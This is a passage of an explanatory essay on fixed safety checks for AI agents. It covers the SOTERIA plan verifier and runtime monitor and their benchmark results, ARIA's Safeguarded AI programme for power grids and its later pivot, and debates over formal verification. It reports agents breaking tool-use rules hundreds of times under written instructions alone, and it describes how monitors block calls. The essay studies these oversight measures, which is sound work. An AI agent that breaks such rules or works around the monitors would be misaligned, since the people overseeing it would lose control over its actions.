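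Checking tool calls one at a time can leave an agent stranded halfway through a task, as in the flight example. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is meant to prevent this by checking the whole plan first. The agent writes a plan made up of steps and branches. A verifier then tests whether each tool receives valid inputs, whether the plan can get stuck and whether every possible path follows the rules. If the plan fails, the agent can revise it up to eight times.

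A monitor also checks each call during the task, because the agent may depart from its plan or start with one that the verifier could not fully approve. After a refusal, the agent can use the plan to find another way to do the task. Checking the plan can also enforce required later actions, such as reading a file back after writing it, which a check on single calls cannot do because the violation is a missing call.

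The tests covered 207 tasks with each of four language models. Agents given only written instructions broke the rules 305 times. They broke them 249 times when a second language model judged each action, 212 times with *AgentSpec*, and never with the new system. That last result mainly tests whether the monitor works, since the monitor enforces the same rules that define a violation. The researchers also corrected and added some rules while auditing the results.

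Claude Opus 4.6 completed 52 percent of airline tasks without breaking a rule when it had only instructions, and 88 percent with the full system. With Gemini 3 Flash, adding the monitor to the verified plans raised this figure from 38 to 62 percent. The share of tasks completed with or without a violation stayed at 62 percent, so in this test the monitor removed the violations without reducing the number of completed tasks.

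The results were less favourable on harder tasks. On a benchmark of work with files, documents and computer terminals, Opus completed 30.2 percent of tasks with instructions alone, including tasks where it broke rules. With the full system it completed 18.6 percent. That is more than the 11.6 percent it completed within the rules without the system, but a company that did not care about the rules would see the number of completed tasks fall by more than a third. On the airline tasks, the system also raised the average cost per task from $0.32 to $0.80.

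Simpler checks can improve results too. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) used small Python programs to check each call's inputs and the state of a database. Blocking a bad change could increase the number of successful tasks, because the agent could not have repaired the database afterwards. *The Verifier Tax* (2026) found a persistent gap between safety and capability when a verifier screened agents' calls. These results are compatible because blocking a call helps when the agent can find a permitted way to reach the goal, but makes the task fail when no such way exists or the agent can't find it.

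### Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple proposed a more ambitious version of the arrangement, with the grid as a leading example. He directed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Experts would turn safety requirements, such as a minimum voltage, into equations and build a mathematical model of the grid. An AI system would then produce a controller and a proof that the controller would keep the grid within those limits. A separate program would check the proof before operators used the controller, and a monitor would check for signs that the real grid no longer matched the model.

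In the proposal, the AI system does the difficult search and the fixed program does the easier job of checking the result, just as an exact N-1 check would verify the output of a learned optimiser. Dalrymple argues that testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a grid may face. He also expects large savings. Britain's National Grid spends more than £3 billion a year on balancing supply and demand, partly because operators keep wide margins when they can't tell how close they are to a blackout.

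His example of the Iberian blackout is weaker. He was writing in June 2025, before investigators had established the causes, and suggested that AI could have helped by managing storage and renewable generation better. The measures the expert panel later recommended were mostly changes to fixed rules.

Critics doubt that the proofs would establish enough about the real world. Dickson points to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 with formally verified software. The proof covered errors in the program but not a defective transistor or the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributed roughly 20 percent of the failure risk to software. By those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 percent. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that if a proof depends on a model of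 the world, someone still has to show that the model is accurate enough.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the wider family of methods, replies that the model only has to give true bounds, not exact predictions. If a model correctly predicts that a line will carry between 80 and 110 megawatts, engineers can rely on a limit of 120 without knowing the exact flow. When measurements fall outside the predicted range, the monitor hands control to a more cautious backup. Hsu and colleagues similarly argue that a safety guarantee applies to stated operating conditions and is not a promise of absolute safety.

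This approach suits systems that engineers understand well, but the bounds still have to be right. A proof that assumed that Spanish generators would control voltage as the rules required would have been valid but of little use in April 2025. A monitor might have detected the rising voltage, but once large plants began to trip, the backup would have had only seconds to act.

Like an overly cautious N-1 limit, a conservative safety test for synthetic DNA would gain certainty by forbidding some safe actions. Some researchers want proof that the products of DNA synthesis machines are safe. Dickson argues that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating an entire human body for years. The defence proposes a narrower test of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. That would be easier to model, though still beyond current capabilities, and it would also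 reject some useful gene therapies.

Both sides see limits to where the method applies. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the method for electrical grids and supply chains but considers it unpromising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal safety specification. Dickson concludes that it will not help with most major AI threats. *In response to critiques* replies that securing power, water and computer networks would limit the harm that hostile people or AI systems could do. That is plausible, but securing those targets would not make a general-purpose AI system itself safe.

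ARIA has since moved the programme away from grids. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected, so a specialised team to develop the necessary abilities seemed less valuable. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into software tools for modelling and proof. According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, it also cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, but let existing projects finish.

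Ammann replaced Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified "gatekeepers" had become less likely. The first applications will be in cybersecurity, though energy dispatch remains on a long list of possible uses. The programme ends in late 2027. Ammann also accepts that a conventional proof that a neural network keeps a grid stable may not be achievable, and suggests training a second network to find a certificate, a mathematical object that is hard to discover but much easier to check.

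The programme has lost the funding round most likely to test the method on grids. ARIA gave other reasons for the change, so this doesn't show that the method fails there. One of Dalrymple's later ideas was a formally verified firewall for the internet connections of power grids and other infrastructure. A firewall applies fixed rules to each message and can block it before it arrives, so it resembles an ordinary veto layer much more than a proof about a neural network would.

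### Deployments that meet the conditions

A fixed veto suits an AI system best when rules can describe the system's possible actions and people have time to correct any harmful ones it misses. AI systems vary in how well they meet these conditions, as the examples below show.

| Deployment | What a rule can measure | How people can undo or delay an action | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling a data centre | Temperature and power | Change the settings back | Conventional cooling controls |
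| Refunds in a shop's own system | Amount, order and customer | Hold the payment | Pass the request to staff |
| Writing code in an isolated copy | Any access outside the copy | Restore the saved copy | Stop the agent |
| Running code on live systems | Only some effects of general commands | Backups or delayed deletion | Stopping may leave a change half finished |
| Medical or political advice | No agreed measure of harm | Little, once someone acts on it | Refusal, which may withhold useful help |

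A data centre's cooling system is the most like a grid because it has sensors and numerical limits, and the servers take some time to overheat. A conventional controller can take over if the learned one approaches a limit. The arrangement also suits refunds, provided that the check uses the shop's own records and limits the total as well as each payment.

How well fixed checks work for a coding agent depends more on where the agent runs than on the model. In an isolated copy of a system, a simple rule can block every outside connection, and engineers can discard the copy if something goes wrong. On a live system, a general command can do almost anything, so checking the text of a command may not reveal its effects. Engineers can make the agent easier to check by replacing general commands with narrow ones, such as restarting a named service, but this makes the agent less flexible and requires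 someone to build a tool for each job.

Advice in free text does not meet the conditions, because the harm depends on what the words mean and what the reader does next. A fixed check can still control the actions attached to the advice. It could stop a medical agent from ordering a drug that the patient's record lists as an allergy, but not from telling the patient to take it.
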